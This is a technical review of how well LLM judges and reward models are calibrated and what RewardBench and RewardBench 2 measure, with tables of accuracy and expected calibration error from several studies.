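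The size of the bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from 50% in the same study. But on summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it picked the same position in both orders 795 times, and 794 of those times it picked the second position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the same position in both orders 106 times, including 68 times for the second position.

Averaging over both orders removes a constant preference for one position. A judge that gives the first answer a probability of 0.95 regardless of content ends up at 0.5, which is the right probability for a judge with no information. But averaging can make a good judge underconfident. Suppose the judge's probability for A would be σ(2) = 0.88 without bias, and the bias adds 3 inside the σ when A comes first and subtracts 3 when A comes second. The two probabilities are then 0.99 and 0.27, and their average is 0.63.

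Averaging the judge's probabilities across both answer orders before choosing a verdict works better than choosing a verdict in each order and combining the two. Wang and colleagues compared these methods with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, allowing it to choose A, B or a tie. Averaging first raised its RewardBench accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%, because the judge was often more certain in one order than in the other.

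### How overconfident are judges?

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models for a verdict and a written confidence on each of 350 JudgeBench pairs. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77% | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.12 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 |
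| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 |

The more accurate judges generally had lower calibration errors. The other readouts did not improve GPT-4o's calibration. Its ECE was 0.47 when Tian and colleagues used the agreement among ten sampled verdicts, and 0.45 when they used the probability of the verdict word. The worst figures may exaggerate the problem. Guessing between two answers should be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 20% suggests that the scoring also counted something else as an error, such as verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

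*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, reports smaller calibration errors. It compares ordinary language models with J1 models, which were fine-tuned as judges. All the models reasoned before giving a verdict. The study compared their confidence with how often they picked the correct answer from a pair on PPE, or the preferred answer on RewardBench. The table gives the ECE for written confidence and for agreement among sampled verdicts.

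| Judge | PPE correctness: written | PPE correctness: sampled | RewardBench: written | RewardBench: sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Llama 70B | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Neither readout was consistently better. Fine-tuning the models as judges improved calibration on PPE for Llama 70B but worsened it for Llama 8B. The written confidences appear well calibrated on RewardBench, but Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's easy pairs, where overconfidence is hard to notice.

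They also trained a probe, a simple linear model that predicts from the judge's internal state whether its verdict is right. On PPE correctness, the probe's ECE was between 0.02 and 0.08, lower than either readout's for each of these six judges. The internal state therefore contains information about likely errors that the judge's stated confidence does not reflect. On RewardBench, the probe underestimated the probability that verdicts were right, with an ECE of 0.07 to 0.19.

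More recent models are still miscalibrated. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge, built on a 2026 model, had an ECE on PPE of 0.09 for general knowledge, 0.10 for graduate-level science, 0.13 for mathematics, 0.20 for instruction following and 0.21 for programming. These figures are for the probability of the verdict word, before any fitting to labelled examples.

Judges also give confident verdicts when the evidence is mixed. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested judges on factual claims for which the right verdict was "conflicting" because there was evidence on both sides. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a panel of three judges answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. Four other current judges gave one-sided verdicts on 21% to 48% of 150 such claims, although the prompt explained the "conflicting" option in detail. When Xu asked two of these four, in a separate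 question, whether the evidence was mixed, they identified the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong.

An overconfident judge's confidence can still be informative. *CAMEL* (2026) found that Qwen3-14B's wrong verdicts on preference pairs were concentrated at low confidence. A developer could use such a judge to find doubtful cases, even if the verdicts it gives with 0.9 confidence are not correct 90% of the time.

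### Rewarding calibration during training

Reinforcement learning usually gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its stated confidence then makes no difference to the reward. Damani and colleagues' method RLCR, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, subtracts a penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model writes. The penalty is the Brier score for a single answer, so the expected reward is highest when the model writes its true probability of being right.

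The squared penalty can never exceed 1, which prevents a model from getting a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrongly. With a logarithmic penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 if it reported this honestly, but it could get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. With the squared penalty, the honest answer gets 0.25 on average and the deliberately wrong one still gets 0.

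The same reward could train a judge if the verdict took the place of the answer. *SanSi* (2026) tested a similar idea on a model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. Its reward subtracts the probability of the sampled option, which on average trains the model to lower its Brier score. In three training runs, the ECE was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training, at about the same accuracy. The experiment did not compare this reward with a plain reward for correct answers, so it does not show how much subtracting the probability helps reinforcement learning.

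For preferences, the natural target is the share of people who prefer each answer. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) reports that fine-tuning judges to match such distributions improved their calibration and greatly reduced their position bias.

### Comparison with classifiers

The published calibration errors are for predictions of different events, and some come from models that were fitted to labelled examples from the same benchmark. *WildReward* (2026) reports the lowest error here, for a reward model that outputs scores. It used half of the test pairs to fit a curve from score gaps to probabilities, then measured ECE on the other half.

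| Reward model and readout | Event | Fitted to benchmark labels | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork classifier, σ(score) | Answer is correct | No | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B judge, verdict word | Answer is correct | No | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| Six judges on PPE, written confidence | Judge picks the correct answer of two | No | 0.07 to 0.21 |
| OPRM with region flooding, ratings | Answer is in the predicted quality tier | No | 0.05 |
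| WildReward, score gap | Better answer has the higher score | Yes | under 0.03 |

Only the first two rows compare a classifier and a judge on the same answers and the same event. The judge does much better, but it was asked whether each answer was correct, while the Skywork classifier learned from preferences and its scores have an arbitrary zero point. The two models had almost equal Brier scores after Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted both to the same 100 labelled answers. So the judge's advantage in this test was that its numbers were usable without labels. To find out whether generating a verdict itself improves calibration, researchers would have to train a judge and a classifier from the same base model on the same labels, then test both on the same event.

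## What do RewardBench and RewardBench 2 measure, and where do reward models fail?

RewardBench and RewardBench 2 measure how often a reward model gives its highest score to the answer that the benchmark labels as best. Leading models now do this almost every time on the original RewardBench, released in 2024. On RewardBench 2, released in June 2025, they are good at rejecting unsafe and off-topic answers but worse at detecting factual errors, mathematical mistakes and failures to follow instructions. Most of the scoring depends only on the order of the reward model's scores, so it doesn't test whether those scores correspond to probabilities. The exception is a small domain called Ties, which compares the sizes of score gaps.

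### RewardBench

Each of RewardBench's 2,985 items has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A reward model gets a point if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. Lambert and colleagues took most of the items from existing datasets and sorted them into four sections:

- Chat (358 pairs) mostly sets a strong model's answer against a much weaker model's.
- Chat Hard (456 pairs) contains trick questions and answers that differ subtly. Most come from LLMBar, a dataset that includes pairs designed to fool judges.
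- Safety (740 pairs) tests whether the reward model prefers refusals of dangerous requests, and real answers to harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.
- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets correct programs against versions with a bug, and reference solutions in mathematics against a model's wrong ones.

The original overall score also includes average accuracy on four older preference test sets, with half the weight of a normal section. Later papers often leave this part out. ArmoRM, a classifier based on Llama 3, therefore has an overall score of 89.0% in the original paper but 90.8% in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026).

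The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the best models of each kind in the original paper.

| Model | Kind | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Classifier | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Classifier | 81.4 | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | Implicit reward | 77.4 | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 |
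| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | Implicit reward | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Judge | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 70.4 |

These models score nearly the same on the Chat section, but their scores span more than 20 points on every other section. The spread is widest on the older sets, where the two implicit rewards did about as well as guessing.

The gap of some 20 points on human preferences does not show that classifiers are better by that much, because the models in the table also differ in base model and training data. Some classifiers, such as UltraRM-13B, were trained on the training portions of the same older datasets, although Starling-RM-34B was not and still reached 71.4%. In the controlled comparison by Lin and colleagues, implicit rewards trailed classifiers by only 3 points on average on unfamiliar data.

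The ranking of the different kinds of reward model also changed quickly. When Lambert and colleagues announced RewardBench, three of the five best models were DPO models. In the paper's later results table, classifiers held the first seven places, and the top three were based on Llama 3. The DPO models' implicit rewards were also more erratic. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 53.6% on the easy Chat section but 69.1% on Chat Hard and 90.4% on Reasoning. Larger Tulu 2 models scored higher overall than smaller ones, but Qwen1.5-72B-Chat scored slightly lower than the 7B version.

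### Scores below chance

Some reward models do worse than guessing on parts of Chat Hard. In the LLMBar Neighbor pairs, the chosen answer follows the prompt, while the rejected one answers a similar but different prompt. If someone asks how to clean a kettle with vinegar, for example, the rejected answer might explain in detail how to clean an oven with baking soda.

| Model | Kind | Natural pairs | Neighbor | GPTInst |
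|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Classifier | 93.0% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Starling-RM-34B | Classifier | 91.0% | 31.3% | 39.1% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | Implicit reward | 71.0% | 83.6% | 62.0% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | Implicit reward | 75.0% | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Implicit reward | 74.0% | 44.0% | 17.4% |

The natural pairs are ordinary answers of differing quality. For the GPTInst pairs, GPT-4 wrote the similar prompt that the rejected answer responds to.

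Starling-RM-34B's accuracy of 31.3% means that it systematically scores the wrong answer higher, so reversing its rankings of these pairs would give 68.7% accuracy. The probability its scores imply for the higher-scored answer is never below 0.5, so on these pairs it is too high by at least 0.19 on average.

Length is probably part of the cause. In the Neighbor pairs, the rejected texts average 712 characters and the chosen ones 287, counting the prompt. In the natural pairs, the two are about equally long, and Starling-RM-34B is right 91% of the time. But length can't explain everything, because several DPO models do well on the Neighbor pairs and badly on the GPTInst pairs, where the rejected answers are also much longer than the chosen ones.

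Some reward models fail on safety by preferring answers to dangerous requests, and others by preferring refusals of harmless ones. UltraRM-13B preferred the refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests, but preferred an answer for 95% of harmless requests that contain alarming words. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat preferred refusals for 93% of the dangerous requests but answers for only 42% of the harmless ones. ArmoRM did well on both, with 93% and 87%. The preference data seem to matter a great deal. Two versions of the DPO-trained Zephyr model differ only in how their developers filtered the same dataset, yet one scored 74.3% on Safety and the other 61.0%.

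### What high RewardBench scores left hidden

RewardBench soon became too easy for reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking* lists classifiers that score 88.4% and 89.7% on Chat Hard, compared with 76.8% for ArmoRM. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an overall score of 97.8% for its best classifier. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes performance as close to saturation. Researchers still use the benchmark, as in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026).

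*MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, a short online note by Lambert, reports that the first Skywork preference mixture, a popular training set, overlapped with RewardBench's prompts. His counts by subset add up to 673 prompts, or 23% of the benchmark, including 233 of the 447 mathematics prompts. He counted any shared run of seven words as an overlap, so some matches may be harmless.

The overlap doesn't seem to explain the high scores. The Skywork developers released a second version of the mixture without the overlapping prompts. In the results that Liu and colleagues collected, the 8B classifier trained on the cleaned data scored 93.1% on RewardBench, compared with 92.5% for the original. The 27B classifier also did slightly better with the cleaned data.

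More seriously, models with these high scores could still be strongly biased towards polished writing. RM-Bench tests reward models on pairs of answers whose content differs only in small details, such as a word that introduces a factual error. In its hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more polished style. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 94.3% on RewardBench but only 42.1% on these hard pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. When the two answers matched in style, its accuracy was 71.9%. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 95.0% on RewardBench and 45.5% on the hard pairs.

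Liu and colleagues found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to above 90%, results on seven newer tests did not consistently improve. They also note that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. The many high scores were therefore weaker evidence of progress than they seemed.

### RewardBench 2: one correct answer among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model gets the point only if it scores the correct answer highest, so random guessing gives 25%.

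About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions that people asked chatbots. Earlier benchmarks mostly reused prompts from tests of language models, so reward models are more likely to have been trained on them. The answers come from 20 language models, except for some that people wrote.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer correct | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where they agree |
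| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | Programs that check the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Right result | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that it should decline | GPT-4o with written rubrics, and a manual check of half the items |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | The way the answers were produced |
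| Ties | 102 | Any of several valid answers | Manual check |

For Focus, a language model slightly rewrote the prompt, and answers to the rewritten prompt were used as wrong answers to the original. They therefore resemble the wrong answers in LLMBar. The researchers checked that this method worked but did not check every item.

A dull answer that obeys a constraint is not clearly better than an excellent one that breaks it, so all four answers to each Precise Instruction Following prompt come from the same language model, which keeps their general quality similar. Malik and colleagues also removed constraints that made answers noticeably worse, such as requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

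Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires ranking the correct answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A reward model that ranks the correct answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time will rank it above all three between 70% and 90% of the time, depending on how often its mistakes fall on the same prompts.

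### Results by domain

The overall score is the plain average of the six domains. The table gives results from the original paper, in per cent.

| Model | Kind | Average | Factuality | Precise IF | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | Judge | 77.2 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Classifier | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
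| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Classifier | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Classifier | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 75.4 | 73.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 90.3 | 92.1 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge | 72.3 | 82.9 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 87.3 | 73.4 | 85.4 |

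The paper's list of 25 leading models contains no implicit rewards. One entry has "DPO" in its name, but it is a classifier that the researchers trained starting from a DPO model.

Models with similar average scores can differ widely in individual categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, and QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a classifier, are half a point apart overall, but Gemini is 18 points ahead on Precise Instruction Following and QRM is 13 points ahead on Factuality. The average is therefore of little use for choosing a reward model to catch factual errors.

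Twelve of the 25 models exceeded 90% on Safety, while none exceeded 55.3% on Precise Instruction Following. A refusal is usually obvious from its first sentence, and in every Safety item the correct answer refuses the request and the three wrong ones comply. A reward model that favoured all refusals would therefore do very well, even though it would wrongly favour refusing harmless requests. The original RewardBench does test for the mistake of refusing harmless requests.

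Reward models have no such shortcut on Precise Instruction Following. To check whether an answer follows the instruction "Answer without the letter u", a reward model has to search the whole answer for one letter, although language models process text as tokens rather than letters. Style helps little because the same model wrote all four answers. Such constraints also have little to do with why people usually prefer one answer to another.

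A judge can write out its checks before giving a verdict, which should help with constraints and mathematics. Two judges did lead on constraints, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35.9% and GPT-4o 33.1%, lower than most of the classifiers. Some of this variation may come from how the judges were asked. Malik and colleagues tested each judge two ways, by having it pick the best of the four answers and by having it rate each answer from 1 to 10, and reported the better result. The ratings were often tied, and ties received only partial credit.

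Results on JudgeBench suggest more clearly that working through a problem helps. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the reasoning model o3-mini averaged 74.8% with low reasoning effort and 86.2% with high effort, while GPT-4o, an ordinary judge, averaged 59.8%. On coding pairs, o3-mini with high effort scored 100% and the best Skywork classifier scored 85.7%. The judges in the RewardBench 2 table also date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current judges perform.

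### How training data and the base model affect the results

Malik and colleagues trained about 120 classifiers to find out what causes these differences. They used two preference datasets. The Tulu mixture has 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o labelled, and the Skywork mixture has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table shows the best classifier they trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each dataset.

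| Domain | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 75.4% | 62.5% | 74.3% |
| Precise IF | 45.0% | 38.1% | 44.4% |
| Math | 63.9% | 66.7% | 61.7% |
| Safety | 86.7% | 92.0% | 89.6% |
| Focus | 76.2% | 92.3% | 90.7% |
| Ties | 69.1% | 71.1% | 76.4% |
| Average | 69.4% | 70.5% | 72.8% |

The Tulu data gave a 13-point advantage on Factuality, and the Skywork data gave a 16-point advantage on Focus. The Skywork mixture's strengths are not surprising, because it includes WildGuard, a safety dataset, and OffsetBias, a dataset for reducing bias in reward models. Training on both datasets kept most of each advantage.

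For mathematics, the base model mattered more than the preference data. A classifier based on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.6%, compared with 61.7% for one based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on the same data. It also scored slightly higher than the 70B Llama classifier, which reached 69.9%. Qwen models are good at solving mathematical problems, and this apparently helps them judge solutions too.

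Starting from an instruction-tuned model also helps. With the same preference data, a classifier built on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.9%, while one built on the instruction-tuned version averaged 72.8%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the averages were 68.2% and 73.3%.

A reward model's base model can also bias its scores. Malik and colleagues had reward models score answers by eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models based on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and those based on Qwen and Tulu showed the same pattern. The effect was slight but held across different training data. A benchmark with answers from only one language model could therefore favour reward models built on that model.

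The usual practice is a single pass through the training data, but a second pass improved accuracy in some cases. Eight of the 18 best classifiers in the experiment were trained with two passes. A second pass can also widen the gaps between scores.

### Ties: a test of score gaps

Some questions have several equally good answers. If the prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should have no strong preference between "red" and "violet" but should score both well above "brown". The Ties domain checks two things for each prompt:

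- whether every correct answer scores above every wrong one
- whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

The domain score is a weighted combination of the two. In the example below, the gap to the wrong answer is the difference between the scores of the lowest-scoring correct answer and "brown".

| Reward model | Red | Green | Violet | Brown (wrong) | Gap to the wrong answer | Spread of correct answers |
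|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| C | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 3.0 |

Model A passes both checks. Model B ranks every correct answer above the wrong one but fails the check on gaps, because its scores imply that 99% of raters would prefer "red" to "violet" and only 57% would prefer "violet" to "brown". Model C fails both checks. An ordinary accuracy test with "red" as the only correct answer would give all three models the same score.

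Ties still does not measure calibration, because it compares score gaps only with each other. Model A would still pass if all its scores were multiplied by 10, but they would then imply that more than 99.9% of raters prefer "red" to "violet". It would also pass if the original scores were divided by 100, but they would then imply that raters prefer a wrong answer almost as often as a right one.

The results depend strongly on model size and training data. Among the Skywork-V2 classifiers based on Qwen3, the Ties score rose from 34.0% with 0.6 billion parameters to 72.9% with 8 billion. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the classifier based on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct scored 62.4% with the Tulu data, 56.0% with the Skywork data and 87.6% with both. Training for three passes through the data instead of one raised the score from 51.7% to 58.2% at a moderate learning rate but lowered it from 40.3%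 to 31.1% at a high one.

Judges that rate answers from 1 to 10 may have an advantage on Ties, since they can easily give the correct answers "red", "green" and "violet" the same number. Such coarse ratings lower their scores in other domains. GPT-4o had the lowest average score of the 25 leading models but scored 78.2% on Ties.

### Which gaps have closed

People and language models together selected and checked the training pairs for Liu and colleagues' Skywork-V2 classifiers. An experimental version, 40M, also uses pairs that this process had discarded, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The table compares the two 8B classifiers based on Llama 3.1 with the best result in each domain among the 25 models Malik and colleagues list.

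| Domain | Best of the 25 models | Skywork-V2 8B | Skywork-V2 8B, 40M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 82.9% | 84.6% | 87.9% |
| Precise IF | 55.3% | 66.2% | 67.8% |
| Math | 81.1% | 77.6% | 83.1% |
| Safety | 96.9% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Focus | 97.6% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Ties | 88.3% | 81.2% | 83.9% |

Models like these make few errors on Safety and Focus. Precise Instruction Following improved the most but remained the weakest domain, with failures on about one prompt in three. Ties is the only domain where neither classifier matched the earlier best. Sensitivity to style on RM-Bench also fell, with accuracy on the hard pairs reaching 86.5% for the standard version and 93.5% for the 40M version.

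In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang (2025) questions whether such gains are real. He suspected that the 40M model had learned features of the benchmarks. Many JudgeBench prompts include an instruction for the language model to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters from the 154 knowledge items, a change that should not affect which answer is right. The 40M model's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 66.9%. Four other Skywork classifiers lost only 5 to 6 points, and the standard version then scored 70.1%, higher than the 40M model.

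Liu and colleagues had removed training examples that shared 13-word sequences with benchmark prompts, and a stricter check found no remaining contamination. But such checks can miss paraphrased questions, and they don't stop a developer from selecting training data that happen to suit a benchmark. This is less of a concern for the RewardBench 2 results because most of its prompts were new in June 2025, whereas Wang notes that the other benchmarks had been public since October 2024.

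As of late 2026, Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 models, marks the benchmark as not saturated. Recent papers often change the test, so their scores are not comparable with the ones above. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses only Math and Safety and splits each item into three comparisons between two answers. The judge has to get all three right, so guessing would score 12.5% instead of 25%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and uses 100 prompts from each of the other domains to develop its judging instructions, so only 60 prompts remain for testing Precise Instruction Following.

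### Limits of the labels and the sample

Even the full domains are small. Precise Instruction Following has 160 prompts, so a score of 42% has a margin of error of about 8 points. For a score of 70% on Math, the margin is about 7 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Precise Instruction Following, 55.3% to 54.4%, is therefore well within the margin of error. All six domains count equally in the average, so prompts in smaller domains have more weight. A Ties prompt has almost five times the weight of a Focus prompt.

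Language models produced many of the labels. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* warns that the original RewardBench favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, and RewardBench 2 may have a similar problem. GPT-4o labelled the Tulu training data and helped label the Factuality answers. Some of the Tulu data's advantage on Factuality could therefore come from matching GPT-4o's judgements rather than recognising errors better. The effect is probably limited, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree with each label, and GPT-4o scored only 56.8% as a judge on this domain. However, requiring agreement removed around 30% of the items, which may well have been the harder ones.

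The Factuality scores may also overstate how well reward models perform in ordinary use. More than half of the items contain errors that a language model was told to make. The task became harder for reward models when Malik and colleagues used only errors that language models had made without being told to.

"Correct" means something different in each domain. A correct answer has the right result in Math, follows a rubric for refusals in Safety, and addresses the prompt in Focus. Every prompt in both benchmarks has at least one correct answer, so neither tests whether a reward model can detect that all the answers are wrong.

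## Does higher benchmark accuracy mean better calibrated scores?

Higher accuracy does not guarantee better calibration, because a reward model's probabilities can change a great deal while its rankings stay the same. Still, among Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, the more accurate ones tend to have lower calibration errors. Some of that correlation would appear even if the models' confidence contained no information about which prompts they get wrong.

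### The same ranking with different probabilities

Suppose a reward model scores answer A 0.85 higher than answer B, which implies that 70% of raters prefer A. Multiplying every score by 3 widens the gap to 2.55 and raises the implied share to 93%. Every answer keeps its rank, so accuracy stays the same on any benchmark. Even the Ties score on RewardBench 2 stays the same, because it only compares score gaps with each other.

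The table shows what happens to 100 pairs with this gap if the higher-scoring answer is the preferred one in 70 of them.

| Scores multiplied by | Accuracy | Implied probability | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 70% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.9998 | 0.30 |

### Calibration on RewardBench 2

Thies and colleagues tested how closely accuracy and calibration are related among public reward models. They took the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and converted each model's scores for a prompt's four answers into the probability that each answer was the best. They then pooled these probabilities, sorted them into ten equal-width bins and calculated the ECE. They left out the Ties subset, where a prompt can have more than four answers and several correct ones.

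Models with a low expected calibration error (ECE) also tended to have high accuracy. ECE correlated most strongly with the overall leaderboard score, but imperfectly, so some models rank noticeably higher on one measure than on the other. Among the domains, ECE correlated most strongly with accuracy on Focus and Safety, and most weakly with accuracy on Math and Precise Instruction Following.

Part of this correlation may be arithmetic. Imagine a model that always gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 and the other three a probability of 0. If it is right on 70 of 100 prompts, then 70% of the answers with a probability of 1 are correct, and so are 30 of the 300 answers with a probability of 0. Its ECE is

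¼ × 0.3 + ¾ × 0.1 = 0.15.

With 90% accuracy, the same calculation gives an ECE of 0.05. For models this confident, the ECE is half the error rate, so ranking them by calibration gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Real reward models are less extreme, but training on single labels widens their score gaps. The closer they come to certainty, the less the correlation shows about whether their confidence is informative.

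The example also shows that an ECE for four answers is not comparable with an ECE for pairs. The model with 70% accuracy is overconfident by 0.30 about its top-scored answers, but its ECE is only 0.15. A model with the same confidence and accuracy on pairs would have an ECE of 0.30.

### Why the correlation differs between domains

Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness is more a matter of degree in Focus and Safety, so a model's confidence can track the quality of the answer. In Math and Precise Instruction Following, a small error can make the whole answer wrong, so confidence may be a poorer guide to correctness.

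This explanation is plausible for a constraint such as avoiding the letter u. It fits Safety less well, because the correct answer to every Safety item is a refusal and the other three answers comply with the request. The explanation also concerns calibration within a domain, whereas the study apparently calculates one ECE for each model across all five domains and correlates it with accuracy in each. A strong correlation for Focus would then mean that models with good overall calibration tend to be accurate on Focus. They could still be badly calibrated there.

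There are more mundane explanations. The table uses the results that Malik and colleagues published for 15 leading classifiers, leaving out two that Thies and colleagues excluded. The spread is the standard deviation of the models' accuracies, and the sampling error is the standard error due to the limited number of prompts.

| Domain | Prompts | Average accuracy | Spread between models | Sampling error |
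|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | 89% | 6.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Safety | 450 | 91% | 4.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Factuality | 475 | 73% | 5.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Math | 183 | 64% | 4.1 points | 3.5 points |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 40% | 3.1 points | 3.9 points |

The pooled ECE gives every prompt the same weight, so larger domains affect it more. Focus and Safety supply 54% of the prompts, while Math and Precise Instruction Following supply 19%. A model whose accuracy is one standard deviation below average makes about 30 extra mistakes on Focus but only 5 on Precise Instruction Following. If models are overconfident, the extra mistakes on Focus will raise the pooled ECE much more.

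Noise probably matters too. On Precise Instruction Following, the classifiers differ by less than the sampling error, so their order may be largely accidental, and an accidental order wouldn't be expected to correlate strongly with anything. Comparing the classifiers' spread with the sampling error somewhat overstates this problem, because all the models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Still, the ratio of spread to sampling error is highest for Focus and Safety and lowest for Math and Precise Instruction Following, which is the pattern Thies and colleagues found.

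Accuracy levels follow nearly the same order, but it is harder to see why the level would matter by itself. If every model scored exactly 90% on a domain, accuracy on that domain would not vary, so it could not correlate with anything.

These explanations are hard to separate with only five domains. Repeating the analysis with 160 prompts from each domain would remove the effect of size, and calculating a separate ECE for each domain would test the original explanation directly. The closest existing evidence is mixed. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was much worse calibrated on instruction following than on general knowledge, which fits the original explanation, but only slightly worse on mathematics. That judge was also a different kind of reward model and assessed one answer at a time.

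### Turning four scores into probabilities

The usual way to extend the Bradley-Terry model to several answers is the Plackett-Luce model. If the four scores are r₁ to r₄, the probability that answer i is the best is

P(i is best) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄)).

The appendix of Thies and colleagues' paper gives a different formula, which divides each raw score by the sum of the raw scores. Reward models output the logarithms of Bradley and Terry's original strengths, so the scores need exponentiating before the division. The formula would be right for the strengths themselves, which are always positive.

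The three sets of scores below differ only by a constant, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves arbitrary.

| Scores of the four answers | Raw scores divided by their sum | Exponentiated first |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.81, 0.11, 0.04, 0.04 |
| 14, 12, 11, 11 | 0.29, 0.25, 0.23, 0.23 | 0.81, 0.11, 0.04, 0.04 |
| 1, −1, −2, −2 | −0.25, 0.25, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.81, 0.11, 0.04, 0.04 |

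In the last row, the printed formula gives the best answer a negative probability and ranks the two worst answers first. In the second row, a model whose scores all lie far from zero would give every answer a probability of about 0.25. Since exactly one answer in four is correct, its ECE would be close to zero however well or badly it ranked them. Park and colleagues warn about this weakness of ECE.

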